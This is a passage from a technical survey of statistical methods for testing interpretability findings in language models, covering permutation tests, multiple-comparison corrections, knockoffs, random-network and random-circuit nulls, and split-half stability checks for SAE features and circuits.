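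Prompt length can also break exchangeability. If the legal prompts are longer and the feature responds to length, the labels are not interchangeable even when law is irrelevant. In simulations, Winkler and colleagues got some of the best results from the Freedman–Lane procedure, which fits the activations using length alone, shuffles the residuals, adds the fitted values back, and recomputes the effect of the label. The resulting p-value is approximate and depends on length having the effect that the fit assumes, which is usually linear.

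### Three corrections for many tests

Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so for 16,000 features, 0.05 becomes about 0.000003. A permutation test needs about 320,000 shuffles to produce a p-value that small. The correction keeps the family-wise error rate, the chance of even one false positive, below 5% regardless of how the features depend on one another, but it is stricter than necessary when they overlap.

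The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls a more lenient error rate, the false discovery rate (FDR), which is the expected share of false positives among the selected features. The researcher sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank k at which the p-value is no more than k × q/m, where q is the tolerated FDR, and selects the first k features. With q = 0.05 and 16,000 features, selecting 100 features requires the 100th p-value to be at most about 0.0003, which takes 3,200 shuffles. If only one feature is real, the requirement is as strict as Bonferroni's. The guarantee also requires the p-values to be independent or dependent only in certain ways, and SAE features that compete to be active may not qualify.

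The maximum statistic is the most natural correction for a search. In each shuffle, the researcher computes all 16,000 differences but records only the largest. A feature counts as significant if its difference in the unshuffled data exceeds 95% of those maxima. *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement*, a paper on brain-imaging statistics, explains why this works: a search makes at least one false positive exactly when its largest null value crosses the threshold. To get a corrected p-value for a feature, the researcher compares its unshuffled difference with the shuffled maxima and applies the usual formula.

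Each shuffle relabels the prompts for all features at once, so it preserves the dependence between features. If the 16,000 features were 1,000 groups of near-copies, the Bonferroni threshold would still be about 4.5 standard errors. The threshold from the maximum statistic would be near 3.9, and researchers wouldn't need to identify the groups to get it.

| Correction | What it limits | Fewest shuffles for 16,000 features at 0.05 |
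|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | Chance of any false positive | About 320,000 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | Expected share of false positives among the selected features | About 3,200 if 100 features pass, 320,000 if one does |
| Maximum statistic | Chance of any false positive | 19 |

At least 19 shuffles are needed to reach a p-value of 1/20, but with so few, the threshold would vary a lot from one run to the next. With 1,000 shuffles, an estimated p-value near 0.05 typically has an error of about 0.007. *The benefits of permutation-based genome-wide association studies* reports the same pattern for genetic searches, where thresholds became more stable as the number of shuffles rose from 100 to 5,000.

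For a simple difference in means, even the larger numbers of shuffles take little compute. The model's activations don't depend on the labels, so the researcher runs the model once and each shuffle only averages the stored numbers again. Pooling the shuffled values of all features into one null distribution to save shuffles would be a mistake, because SAE features differ far too much in how often and how strongly they are active. Winkler and colleagues describe early brain-imaging studies that pooled voxels this way, and they object that it assumes every voxel has the same null distribution.

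Those differences also affect the maximum statistic. If one feature's activations run into the hundreds and another's stay below 1, the first will supply the maximum in nearly every shuffle. The test still controls false positives, but the second feature can never reach the threshold. The usual solution is to divide each feature's difference by its standard error. No scaling fixes the problem for very rare features. If half the prompts are legal, a feature active on only five prompts can't get an uncorrected p-value much below 1/32. Researchers can drop such features before testing, provided they judge activity over all prompts without looking at the labels.

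The maximum statistic also works for circuits. A researcher can average each edge's patching effect within each template, flip the signs of whole templates for all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small together, and record the largest absolute average. The null hypothesis is then that an edge's average effect is exactly zero. But many edges probably have some tiny effect, so with enough templates the test would flag edges that hardly matter.

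### The maximum statistic in the steering-grids study

In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) used the maximum statistic to study the philosophical vocabulary that small chat models use when asked open questions about themselves. They gave Qwen3-1.7B 20 introspective questions and 20 practical requests, such as a recipe for tomato soup, and collected 100 answers to each prompt. They compared 1,633 introspective answers that used this vocabulary with 1,994 practical answers on about 32,000 SAE features.

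The largest difference in mean activation was 31.55. The null distribution came from randomly assigning the answers to groups of the original sizes 200 times and recording the largest difference each time. These maxima averaged 1.43, and 95% of them lay between 0.60 and 3.34. None reached 31.55, so the p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005.

They used raw differences because a z-scored statistic had given misleading results. The z-score divided each feature's difference by the standard deviation of the differences across all features. That standard deviation is large under the real labels, because many features differ, but it shrinks to little more than reconstruction noise under random labels, where nearly all the differences are close to zero. Dividing by such a small number inflates the differences that remain. Suppose the real labels give a maximum difference of 30 and a standard deviation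 of 1, while a shuffle gives 1.5 and 0.03. The maximum z-scores are then 30 and 50, so the random labels score higher than the real ones. Dividing by each feature's own standard error avoids this, because that error doesn't shrink when the other features stop differing.

The weak point is that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen shuffled single answers, although every hundred answers came from the same question and were surely correlated. Shuffling whole questions would have been safer. If the correlation between answers to the same question were 0.2, the shuffled maxima would be very roughly 4.6 times as large, or about 6.5 on average, which is still well short of 31.55. So the result probably holds, though 1/201 isn't its correct p-value. The null hypothesis is also easy to reject, because one group of answers discusses consciousness and the other discusses soup and flat tyres. It would be astonishing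 if none of 32,000 features differed between them.

### Repeating the whole search in every shuffle

Each shuffle of the labels should repeat the whole search and record the score of the best feature it finds. Shuffling the labels only for the feature that scored best with the real labels compares the best of 16,000 features with a single ordinary one. If all 16,000 are noise, that test would give the best feature a p-value of about 1 in 30,000, whereas repeating the search in every shuffle would give it a p-value around 0.5. Each shuffle should also repeat every other choice that used the labels, including layer, token position and threshold.

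A small pilot on Qwen2.5-1.5B, described on a forum in 2026, searched about 396,000 directions in the model's weights for neurons that write particular programming idioms. All 13 idioms passed a comparison with 500 random directions, none of which scored at all. But a search that wide will find some high-scoring directions by chance, and a sample of 500 is much less likely to include any. When the random search was as wide as the real one, the advantage disappeared, with the real neurons scoring between 0.7 and 1.8 times as well as the random directions.

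The same pilot seemed to find 41 SAE features that picked out a category, such as humans, with at least 90% precision on held-out text. Shuffled labels produced five such features, and random directions produced 23. After a redesign that compared each feature with the best of 24,576 random directions, none of the 41 remained. The pilot shows that the original count of 41 was not evidence for the features, but it can't show that they were meaningless, because the redesign also changed the scoring and each feature had only about eight usable activations.

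Refitting after each shuffle can make a null much harder to beat. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which concerns claims about how models explain their own answers, compares two nulls for a direction fitted to a model's activations. One was a random direction with the same statistical profile as the activations. The other was a direction refitted after shuffling the answer labels, which was stricter and was the one that separated real effects from artefacts. Shuffling can also weaken the null if the shuffled labels leave the fit with less usable information than the real ones, but the study found that this never happened in 200 shuffles per fold of the data.

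Such reruns take a lot of computation when the search includes training. *Interpretable machine learning predicts Parkinson's disease severity* (2026) reports 200 reruns of an entire tuning, fitting and testing procedure on brain scans, each with patients' outcomes shuffled. The smallest p-value that 200 reruns can produce is 1/201.

A separate test set makes it unnecessary to rerun the search for each shuffle. If the researcher chose the feature without using the test labels, shuffling only those labels gives a valid test, because the search could not have fit them. *Seeing Beyond the Lesion* (2026), a study of disease recognition from tissue images, uses 10,000 shuffles of the held-out labels and keeps the trained models' predictions fixed. The p-value applies to the predictor or feature the search found and does not measure whether a second search would find the same one.

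### Shuffling matches between two SAEs

Researchers can shuffle pairings as well as labels. In the study of feature pairs from differently seeded SAEs, Li also checked how often arbitrary pairs would pass. A pair passed when the effects of the two ablations differed by at most half the size of the first effect. Of the 512 matched pairs sampled in each of three settings, 54, 230 and 356 passed. Li then gave each feature another sampled feature's match, using three permutations per setting, and none of the 4,608 permuted pairs passed.

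Two trained features therefore don't pass merely because both come from trained SAEs. Li added this control after seeing the main results and notes that it can't isolate what training the SAE's directions contributes, because it changes only the matching. With three permutations, a formal test of each setting's pairing can't produce a p-value below 1/4, but few readers will want such a test when even the weakest setting has 54 passes against none. The larger limitation is that a randomly chosen partner is easy to beat, since two arbitrary features usually point in unrelated directions and respond to different images. Swapping partners only among features that respond to similar images would be a harder test of whether the matching found the right counterpart.

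### Knockoffs

Testing features one at a time can't distinguish a feature that carries information about the label from one that merely accompanies it. Suppose one feature responds to contracts and another to the word "shall", which is common in contracts. Both will differ between legal and non-legal prompts, so both will pass the test. *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) presents model-X knockoffs, a method for the narrower question of which variables are informative once all the others are known.

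The researcher gives every feature a synthetic copy, its knockoff. The copies have the same pattern of correlations as the originals, so closely that swapping a feature with its copy leaves the joint distribution unchanged, but the researcher makes them without looking at the labels. A classifier then learns to predict the label from originals and copies together. For each feature, W is the size of the original's coefficient minus the size of the copy's. If a feature adds nothing, its W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features with W below −t is therefore an estimate of how many useless ones have W above t. The researcher chooses the smallest t for which

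(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q,

and selects the features with W of at least t. This keeps the FDR at or below q.

In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) applied the method to an SAE on Pythia-70M, a small language model, using 4,096 film-review sentences labeled positive or negative. The procedure needed more sentences than features, so Enkhbayar kept only the 512 most active of the 32,768 features. At q = 0.1, 129 of the 512 passed. The formula implies that at most 11 features had a W at or below the negative of the threshold.

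Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the 512 features carry sentiment information and three-quarters don't. The second claim doesn't follow, because a feature that carries sentiment information can still miss the threshold if its signal is weak or if another feature carries the same information. An FDR of 0.1 limits the average share of false positives to 10% over many repetitions, so more than 10% of the 129 features that passed could be false.

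The guarantee also requires independent prompts and a known joint distribution of the features. Enkhbayar approximated that distribution with a Gaussian, which poorly describes features that are exactly zero on most text. Barber and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robust inference with knockoffs* that the FDR rises in proportion to the error in estimating how each feature depends on the others. A moderately wrong approximation may therefore raise the FDR only moderately, but nobody has measured how wrong the Gaussian is here. The 129 features are better candidates than a plain ranking would supply, but their true FDR could be well above 10%.

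### Size, cause and generality

A small p-value doesn't measure the size of an effect. The steering-grids study would have reported a p-value of 1/201 for any maximum above all 200 shuffled ones, whether it was slightly larger or ten times as large. Because prompts are easy to produce, a researcher can usually collect enough of them to make a trivial difference in activation significant. The size of the difference, with an interval around it, is more informative.

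A significant permutation test does not establish that the model uses the feature. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give an example from Gemma-2-9B, which completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" 34.9% of the time. They ranked features with a statistical method that measures how informative their activations are. Ablating the top feature barely changed the probability, while ablating the 23rd raised it to 40.3%. They chose this example after seeing the results, but their broader findings are consistent with it. Features selected by gradient had larger ablation effects on held-out prompts than features selected by correlation or rank tests.

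They also proved that more data wouldn't solve the problem. Ordinary prompts move a model's activations in only some directions, and ablating or amplifying a feature can push them in others. Two models could then behave identically on every prompt in the data but respond in opposite ways to the intervention. No statistic computed from activations and outputs alone can distinguish such models, however small its p-value, so researchers have to intervene or at least compute gradients.

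Finally, a low p-value shows that a feature distinguishes the two sets of prompts, but not which difference between them it responds to. If all the legal prompts are formal and the others are chatty, a feature for formality will pass every test described here, regardless of the number of shuffles or the correction used. Shuffling whole templates doesn't help, since every legal template is formal. The researcher needs formal prompts about something other than law, or informal ones about law.

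## Random models, random features and random circuits as comparisons

A permutation test shuffles the labels but leaves the model unchanged, so it can't show whether a result depends on training. Suppose a feature in layer 6 separates legal from non-legal prompts, and the difference survives a permutation test with the maximum statistic. Chance is then an unlikely explanation, but an untrained model with the same architecture might contain an equally good feature, or almost any feature that is active as often might separate the prompts equally well. To check these possibilities, researchers randomise something other than the labels, such as the model's weights, the feature's direction or the choice of edges.

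Each null keeps some things fixed and randomises the rest. If the real result clearly beats a null, what that null kept fixed is not enough to produce the result. In the table below, a token's embedding is the list of numbers the model assigns to the token before the first layer.

| Null | What it keeps fixed | Rival explanation it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The model, the prompts and their activations | The feature matches the labels by luck |
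| Random weights throughout | The architecture, the prompts and the labels | Any network of this design gives the result, trained or not |
| Random weights except the embeddings | The architecture and the trained embeddings | The information was already in the embeddings |
| Partly re-initialised layers | All trained weights outside the chosen layers | The rest of the model gives the result without what those layers learned |
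| Random rotation of the activations | Distances and angles between activations | Any set of axes, or any mapping between two models, would do |
| Random directions | The trained model and its activations | Any direction in the layer would do |
| Features matched on firing rate | The trained SAE and how often the feature is active | Any equally active feature would do |
| Random circuits of equal size | The trained model and the number of edges | Any part of the model that large would do |

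A null control is useful only if it can change the measure being tested. Rotating a layer's activations mixes its neurons together, so a claim about neuron 300 should fail afterwards, but a linear probe can learn the rotated directions and will score as well as before. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* found that linear CKA, a common score for the similarity of two models' activations, also stayed the same after a random rotation destroyed the proposed mapping between them.

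### The dead salmon

Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis of the time found voxels that seemed to respond. A typical scan has about 130,000 voxels, so about 130 would pass a threshold of p < 0.001 by chance. After the researchers corrected for these chance results, no active regions remained, according to Science News' *Trawling the brain*.

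*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls an analysis a "dead salmon" if it finds an explanation in a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. Its simplest example uses BERT, a 2018 language model from Google, with random instead of trained weights. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some patterns in the random network's activations correlated (p < 0.05) with whether the review was positive. A probe also predicted the label better than chance on unseen sentences.

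As with the salmon, correcting for multiple tests removes the weak correlations. The harder cases are effects that are well above chance but no larger than in a random network. The correction doesn't remove these, because they aren't due to luck.

The paper's remedy is to test against random networks instead of shuffled labels. The researcher chooses a statistic, such as a probe's accuracy, and computes it on the trained model. They then build many networks with the same architecture but random weights, and rerun the whole method on each to get its statistic. The trained model's rank among the random networks gives the p-value, by the same formula as for shuffles. For an SAE feature, rerunning the whole method means training a new SAE on every random network, which takes a lot of compute. Rotations and re-initialised layers take much less when the method needs no retraining.

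### Probes on 100 random BERTs

The paper applied this test to sentiment, using 1,000 film-review sentences. For each layer of BERT, it averaged the activations over the sentence, trained a linear probe to predict positive or negative, and scored the probe on held-out sentences. It did the same on 100 randomly re-initialised copies of BERT. Probes on every layer of the trained model beat chance by a wide margin, but at no layer was their accuracy statistically distinguishable from that of probes on the random copies.

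The likely reason is that a random network still gives each word its own consistent numbers. The average over a sentence therefore depends on the words in it, and a probe trained on labelled sentences can learn to associate the effect of "terrible" with bad reviews. BERT's trained layers may still add information about sentiment. The trained model's advantage over the random copies grew towards the later layers, and a test with more sentences might have detected it.

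The second task was to label each word's part of speech in 500 sentences. The trained model's accuracy peaked in the middle layers, as earlier studies had found, and only those layers were significantly better than the random copies. The effects were much smaller when measured against the random copies than against the usual baseline of always guessing the most common label.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns against concluding that the other layers lack information about parts of speech. Much of this information is available from the token embeddings and survives a pass through random layers, so a probe can find it nearly everywhere. The comparison measures how much the trained layers add, so a layer that adds little can still contain a lot of this information. The paper also calls the removal of dead salmons a low bar, since several incompatible explanations may all beat a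 random network.

### Why a second prompt set cannot replace a null

A third experiment in the paper used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M, a small language model, on their names. This time the random networks kept the trained embeddings and had random weights only in the layers above them. A probe on the embeddings alone reached an R² of about 0.45, meaning it accounted for 45% of the variation in the coordinates. After the random layers, R² was still about 0.38. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the final layers the difference was about 25 standard deviations of the random results.

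Suppose a researcher looks only at the trained model and reports that its middle layers compute where places are. A probe fitted on half the place names works on the other half, and it works again when the names are put into new templates. It would probably also work on names taken from novels or news reports. But a probe on the final layer of a network with random layers also passes the first check, with an R² of 0.38 on place names it had not seen. The embeddings already contained the location, and the embedding of "Lagos" is the same in every prompt.

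A single feature can also replicate across prompt sets when the model's layers have computed nothing relevant to it. In most language models, each layer adds its output to its input, so a trace of the embedding remains in later layers. A direction that happens to align with the embeddings of "subpoena", "plaintiff" and "statute" will separate legal from non-legal prompts in layer 6 even if the first six layers computed nothing about law. Splitting the prompts by template won't expose this, and adding more will only make the p-value smaller. Any result that the architecture and embeddings produce on their own will replicate on every disjoint prompt set with the same kind of words, so the researcher can find the problem only by changing the model.

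The comparison refutes the claim that the middle layers produced most of the model's representation of location. The weaker claim that the model represents location somewhere is still right, because embeddings are learned in training. Like a permutation test, a random-weight null uses the original prompts, so it can't show whether a feature represents law or formality.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

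Researchers often judge SAE features by automated interpretability scores. One language model reads text on which a feature was active and writes a short description, such as "words about deadlines". A language model then uses the description to judge whether marked words in other examples activate the feature. A high score means the description predicts the feature's activity.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, asked whether these scores depend on the model having been trained. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, in five versions:

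- the trained model
- the same model with every weight replaced by random numbers of the same average and spread
- the same, but with the trained embeddings kept
- the model as it was before its first training step
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that no word had a consistent representation

For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the version with noise inputs scored close to chance. The gap between the trained and random versions was wider for the smallest models. The contrast with the noise version suggests that consistent word representations are enough for a good score. Heap and colleagues also found in toy experiments that random layers preserve, or even strengthen, the sparse structure of their inputs, but they leave open which effect explains the language-model results.

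The trained model's features were more sophisticated than those of the random versions. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained model, the spread grew from layer to layer, as one would expect if later features respond to more abstract properties. In the random versions, it generally stayed low, which means that many features responded to just one or a few tokens. Such a feature is easy to describe and will recur on every prompt set that contains its token, even though the random model has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues stress that SAEs may still find learned computations in trained models, but that a high average score isn't evidence that they have.

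Some methods pass a random-weight test. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for meaningful features in single dimensions of a model's activations. None of 175 features reached the threshold for discovery in untrained versions of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, and 11 did in an untrained Mistral 7B. The untrained models still scored between 0.60 and 0.68, above the 0.50 expected from guessing, and the paper attributes the excess to similarities between the input embeddings. The control used a single random seed, so it can't measure how much untrained models differ from one another.

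### SAEs with random directions

Researchers can also keep the trained model and randomise parts of the SAE. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested three versions of this on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. The first fixed every feature's direction at random, the second fixed random values for the weights that determine which text activates each feature, and the third let each direction move only a limited distance from its random start. The third version nearly matched a fully trained SAE on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), on identifying concepts such as sentiment (0.69 against 0.72) and on editing facts in the model (0.73 against 0.72).

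The limited version can still learn a lot, so these numbers are less damning than they look. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, but a unit vector within this limit can still have a learned component of length 0.6. The SAE could also freely learn when to activate each feature. With completely fixed directions, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. When the researchers instead fixed the weights that determine when features activate, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7 on interpretability.

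The evidence is stronger for the concept test, which picks the single feature that best separates examples with a concept from examples without it. In one setting, fixed random directions scored 0.70, the same as the trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that this happens because the SAE has tens of thousands of features, so some will line up with a concept by chance. The score therefore can't support a claim that training the SAE found the right directions, even if it replicates across many prompt sets.

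### Hypothesis tests for circuits

For circuits, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual informal criteria into five statistical tests. They applied them to four circuits that researchers had found in trained models:

- the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small
- a "greater-than" circuit, also in GPT-2 small, which completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year
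- an induction circuit in a small model, which continues repeated text, such as "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley"
- a docstring circuit in another small model, which predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function

They also tested two synthetic circuits, taken from models that a program had built to carry out known algorithms.

| Test | Null hypothesis | Result needed to pass | Which of the four pass |
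|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit and the full model are about equally likely to score higher on a prompt | Null not rejected | None |
| Independence | Without the circuit, the model's scores are unrelated to the full model's scores | Null not rejected | Induction |
| Minimality | Removing an edge of the circuit matters more than removing a randomly added edge, over 90% of the time | Null not rejected for any edge | Induction, docstring |
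| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than a random circuit less than 90% of the time | Null rejected | All four, up to different sizes of random circuit |
| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random circuit at most 90% of the time | Null rejected | All four, or all but docstring, depending on the random circuits |

The synthetic circuits passed the first three tests, which shows that a real circuit can pass them. The IOI circuit failed all three. Its failure on equivalence is unsurprising because Wang and colleagues had found that it recovered only 87% of the full model's logit difference. Shi and colleagues could also remove about 20% of its edges, and about half of those in the greater-than circuit, with little loss of faithfulness.

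The last two tests need a reference distribution of random circuits. Shi and colleagues took random walks through the model's computation graph from the input to the output, and combined the paths until the circuit had the required number of edges. They drew 100 such circuits for each comparison. Circuits built from whole paths are a stricter comparison than randomly chosen single edges, many of which would connect to nothing else in the circuit.

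The test gets harder as the random circuits get larger, because a larger random circuit is more likely to contain the real one and should then be about as faithful. The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. The induction and docstring circuits were more faithful than random circuits with 30% of the edges. So even the circuits that failed the strict tests were far from arbitrary parts of the model.

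In the partial necessity test, removing each of the four circuits did more damage than removing random circuits drawn from the rest of the model, but the docstring circuit no longer passed when the random circuits could include its edges. When Shi and colleagues patched in activations from corrupted prompts, removing the entire model did less damage than removing only the IOI or greater-than circuit. This didn't happen when they set activations to zero, and they concluded that damage alone is not enough to judge a circuit.

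A circuit passes the strict tests unless they detect a problem, so using fewer prompts makes it easier to pass. A circuit that outscores the full model on 70% of prompts is clearly not equivalent to it, but would usually pass with ten prompts and almost certainly fail with 1,000. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real difference. The sufficiency and partial necessity tests don't have this problem, because passing them requires positive evidence.

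### Comparisons that are too easy to beat

Most randomly chosen parts of a model have little effect on its output. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), ablating 11 random neurons left the probability of the right word at 99.8% of its original value, while ablating a 20-neuron circuit typically cut it to about 12%. The difference is real, but nearly any set of neurons that affects the output would beat random neurons. Likewise, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares each of 75 circuits with 100 random edge sets of the same size. All 75 beat every random set, so the comparison doesn't help readers decide which circuits to believe.

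Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, show that a harder comparison can change the conclusion. They extracted circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks, the parts of a layer that process each token separately, for six tasks in five models. The tasks included IOI, addition and science questions. Their random sets matched each circuit in size and number of components of each type. Matching by type matters because MLP blocks were heavily over-represented in the circuits. For most tasks, ablating the circuit reduced accuracy on held-out prompts more than ablating the matched random set.

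They then replaced the random sets with the circuits of other tasks. With a refined version of edge attribution patching, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. With a different attribution method, the gap was 5.4 points. The circuits for unrelated tasks were largely the same, and in Llama-3.2-3B all six shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. For circuits made of individual neurons, the gap was 27 to 29 points.

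A circuit made of components that matter for many tasks would replicate very well on new addition prompts and outperform random circuits. A researcher could therefore pass both checks and still be wrong to call it the circuit for addition. The right comparison for testing whether a circuit is specific to one task is therefore another task's circuit.

### Matching features, and nulls that nothing can beat

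Comparison features also need to be active about as often and about as strongly as the feature being tested, which is how *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* chooses them. If a legal feature is active on 10% of tokens and a randomly chosen feature on 0.1%, ablating the legal feature interferes with a hundred times as many tokens, so it will probably change the output more, whether or not the feature has anything to do with law.

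A random baseline can match a trained model on an average and still differ from it in large ways. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) compares a trained SAE with a random one of the same width, tuned to have nearly the same mean number of active features per token (123 and 128). But the random SAE's median was only 50, so a minority of tokens with very many active features must have raised its mean. About 11% of its features were never active on the tuning sample. The trained SAE did much better, but some of its advantage could come from these differences in activity.

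Closely matched comparison features may not exist. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) studies features that respond to one token and looks for comparison features whose directions are equally close to that token's embedding. The target was to match their cosine similarities to the embedding within 0.02. When too few features met it, the study used the nearest available, and for these the typical gap was 0.18 in one family of SAEs and 0.51 in another. Such gaps are probably hard to avoid, because a feature very close to a token's embedding will usually be a single-token feature itself. The single-token features had larger effects than their nearest comparisons in all but one setting, but with gaps that wide, closeness to the embedding could still explain part of the difference.

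A null can also be impossible to beat. In *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) drew random directions with the same covariance as the model's activations, which is normally a sensible way to make them realistic. But in Qwen2.5-7B a single dimension accounted for 59% of the variance, so nearly all the random directions pointed along it. When he measured how much of each direction lay within a small set of directions related to morality, the top 5% of random directions scored above 0.92 out of 1, so a real direction could hardly do better. The main fix is to rescale every dimension to the same variance. Random circuits can be poor comparisons for a similar reason. In *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), random circuits with more than 1,000 edges touch every component, so they all support the same claim.

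Researchers can detect such a null with a positive control, a test of something that ought to pass. At one token position in OLMo-3-7B, Reblitz-Richardson tested directions already known to carry moral content. They scored between 0.40 and 0.47, below the 0.557 cut-off for the top 5% of random directions. A new direction that scored 0.45 there would have looked unrelated to morality, even though the known moral directions scored about the same. The activations at that position vary in only about 15 effective dimensions, too few for the test to separate moral directions from random ones.

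## Split-half and bootstrap checks of how stable a finding is

A circuit can far outperform random circuits even if many of its edges were selected only because of the particular prompts used to find it. Researchers can check for this by rerunning the search on different samples from the same set of prompts and counting how many edges reappear.

### Splitting the prompts in half

In a split-half check, the researcher shuffles the prompts, divides them into two halves, keeping each clean prompt in the same half as its corrupted version, and runs the whole search on each half separately. If the method keeps the 200 highest-scoring edges, the researcher gets two circuits of 200 edges and computes their Jaccard index. One split may give a high overlap by chance, so the researcher repeats the procedure with new shuffles, usually ten or more, and averages the results. The spread across shuffles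 doesn't show how much the average would change with new prompts, because every shuffle reuses the same ones. The researcher can check features the same way, for example by comparing the 100 features that best separate legal from non-legal prompts in each half.

The Jaccard index has a simple chance level. Suppose two circuits each contain k edges drawn at random from the model's E edges. Each edge of one circuit has a probability of k/E of being in the other, so they share k²/E edges on average, and together they contain 2k − k²/E distinct edges. Dividing the two numbers gives a chance level of about

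k / (2E − k).

Two circuits of 200 edges each, chosen at random from the 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, would have an average Jaccard index of about 0.003. This chance level rises quickly as circuits take up more of the model, reaching 0.33 when each contains half of all edges and 0.54 when each contains 70%. An index of 0.5 is therefore far above chance for two 200-edge circuits, but slightly below chance for two that each contain 70% of the edges.

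The index is also lower than a simple percentage of shared edges. Two equally large circuits with an index of J share 2J/(1 + J) of their edges, so an index of 0.5 means that they share two-thirds of them, and 0.8 means 89%.

### The Spearman–Brown correction

Each half contains only half the prompts, so its edge scores are noisier than those from the full set. A split-half check therefore understates how stable the full-set result is. Psychologists have the same problem when they correlate people's scores on two halves of a questionnaire, and Charles Spearman and William Brown each published a correction in 1910. If r is the correlation between the halves, the estimated reliability of the full set is

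2r / (1 + r).

If the edge scores from two halves of a prompt set correlate at r, the scores from two full-sized sets should correlate at 2r/(1 + r). To derive this, let T be the variance of the true effects across edges and N the variance of the noise in each half. The noise is independent between the halves, so r = T/(T + N). Averaging the halves cuts the noise variance to N/2, so the correlation between full-sized sets should be T/(T + N/2), which equals 2r/(1 + r). For example, if the halves correlate at 0.6, two full-sized sets should correlate at about 0.75.

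The Spearman–Brown correction doesn't work for the Jaccard index, which depends on what happens near the cut-off. Suppose 75 edges have large effects and thousands of others have small, equal ones. A method that keeps 100 edges will find the 75 in both halves and fill the other 25 places more or less at random. The two circuits then share 75 edges out of 125, for an index of 0.6. Spearman–Brown would predict 0.75 for the full set, but the index would stay at 0.6 however many prompts the researcher added, because the last 25 places would still be filled at random. If 25 of the weaker edges were slightly stronger than the rest, enough prompts would raise the index to 1. The researcher can't distinguish these cases using a single value of the index, but can rerun the check on samples of several sizes to see whether the overlap is still rising.

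### Split halves of judge circuits

*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* applies the split-half check to five models that rate texts from 1 to 5. The tasks are to rate a sentence's grammar, whether one sentence follows from another, how similar two sentences are, how helpful a chatbot's reply is, and how positive a review is. Each task has between 145 and 189 prompt pairs, the same number for every model, so each half contains fewer than 100. The table gives the average Jaccard index over ten splits for the top 100 edges.

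| Model | Grammar | Inference | Similarity | Helpfulness | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.72 | – | 0.77 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.78 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.34 |

Every value is far above the chance level, which is below 0.07, but exceeding the overlap of random edges is a weak test. A stricter test is to compare these values with the overlap between circuits for different rating tasks, which was between 0.24 and 0.49 in two of the models. For helpfulness and for reviews, Gemma-3-12B's circuits from the two halves overlap no more than that. The comparison is loose because the circuits for different tasks came from whole prompt sets rather than halves. Still, it suggests that much of what recurs in these two circuits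 is common to rating tasks in general.

These are also the two circuits whose faithfulness was near zero, and *Judge Circuits* calls them reliable but unfaithful. "Reliable" is too strong for circuits that share only about 40% of their edges, though that overlap is well above chance. Circuits can overlap without being faithful if the attribution method produces the same errors on both halves, for instance because its gradient approximation is wrong for the same edges each time.

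A circuit can also be unstable but faithful. In Gemma-3-27B, restoring five edges on a corrupted prompt recovered nearly all of the helpfulness judgement, although the top 100 edges had an index of only 0.29. If five edges account for most of the effect, the other 95 probably have weak effects and mostly random ranks. A split-half check on the top five would have been more informative.

Using 500 pairs instead of 145 raised the index for Gemma-3-12B's review circuit from 0.22 to 0.47, so some of the instability was ordinary sampling noise. *Judge Circuits* explains the low values for Gemma-3-27B differently. It suggests that the larger model has several equivalent pathways and that each half picks out different ones. As evidence, it notes that the circuits from the two halves overlapped more in their components, with an index of about 0.66 on grammar and similarity. But noise among nearly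 tied edges would also produce this pattern, and overlap alone can't establish that different edges do the same job.

### Bootstrap samples

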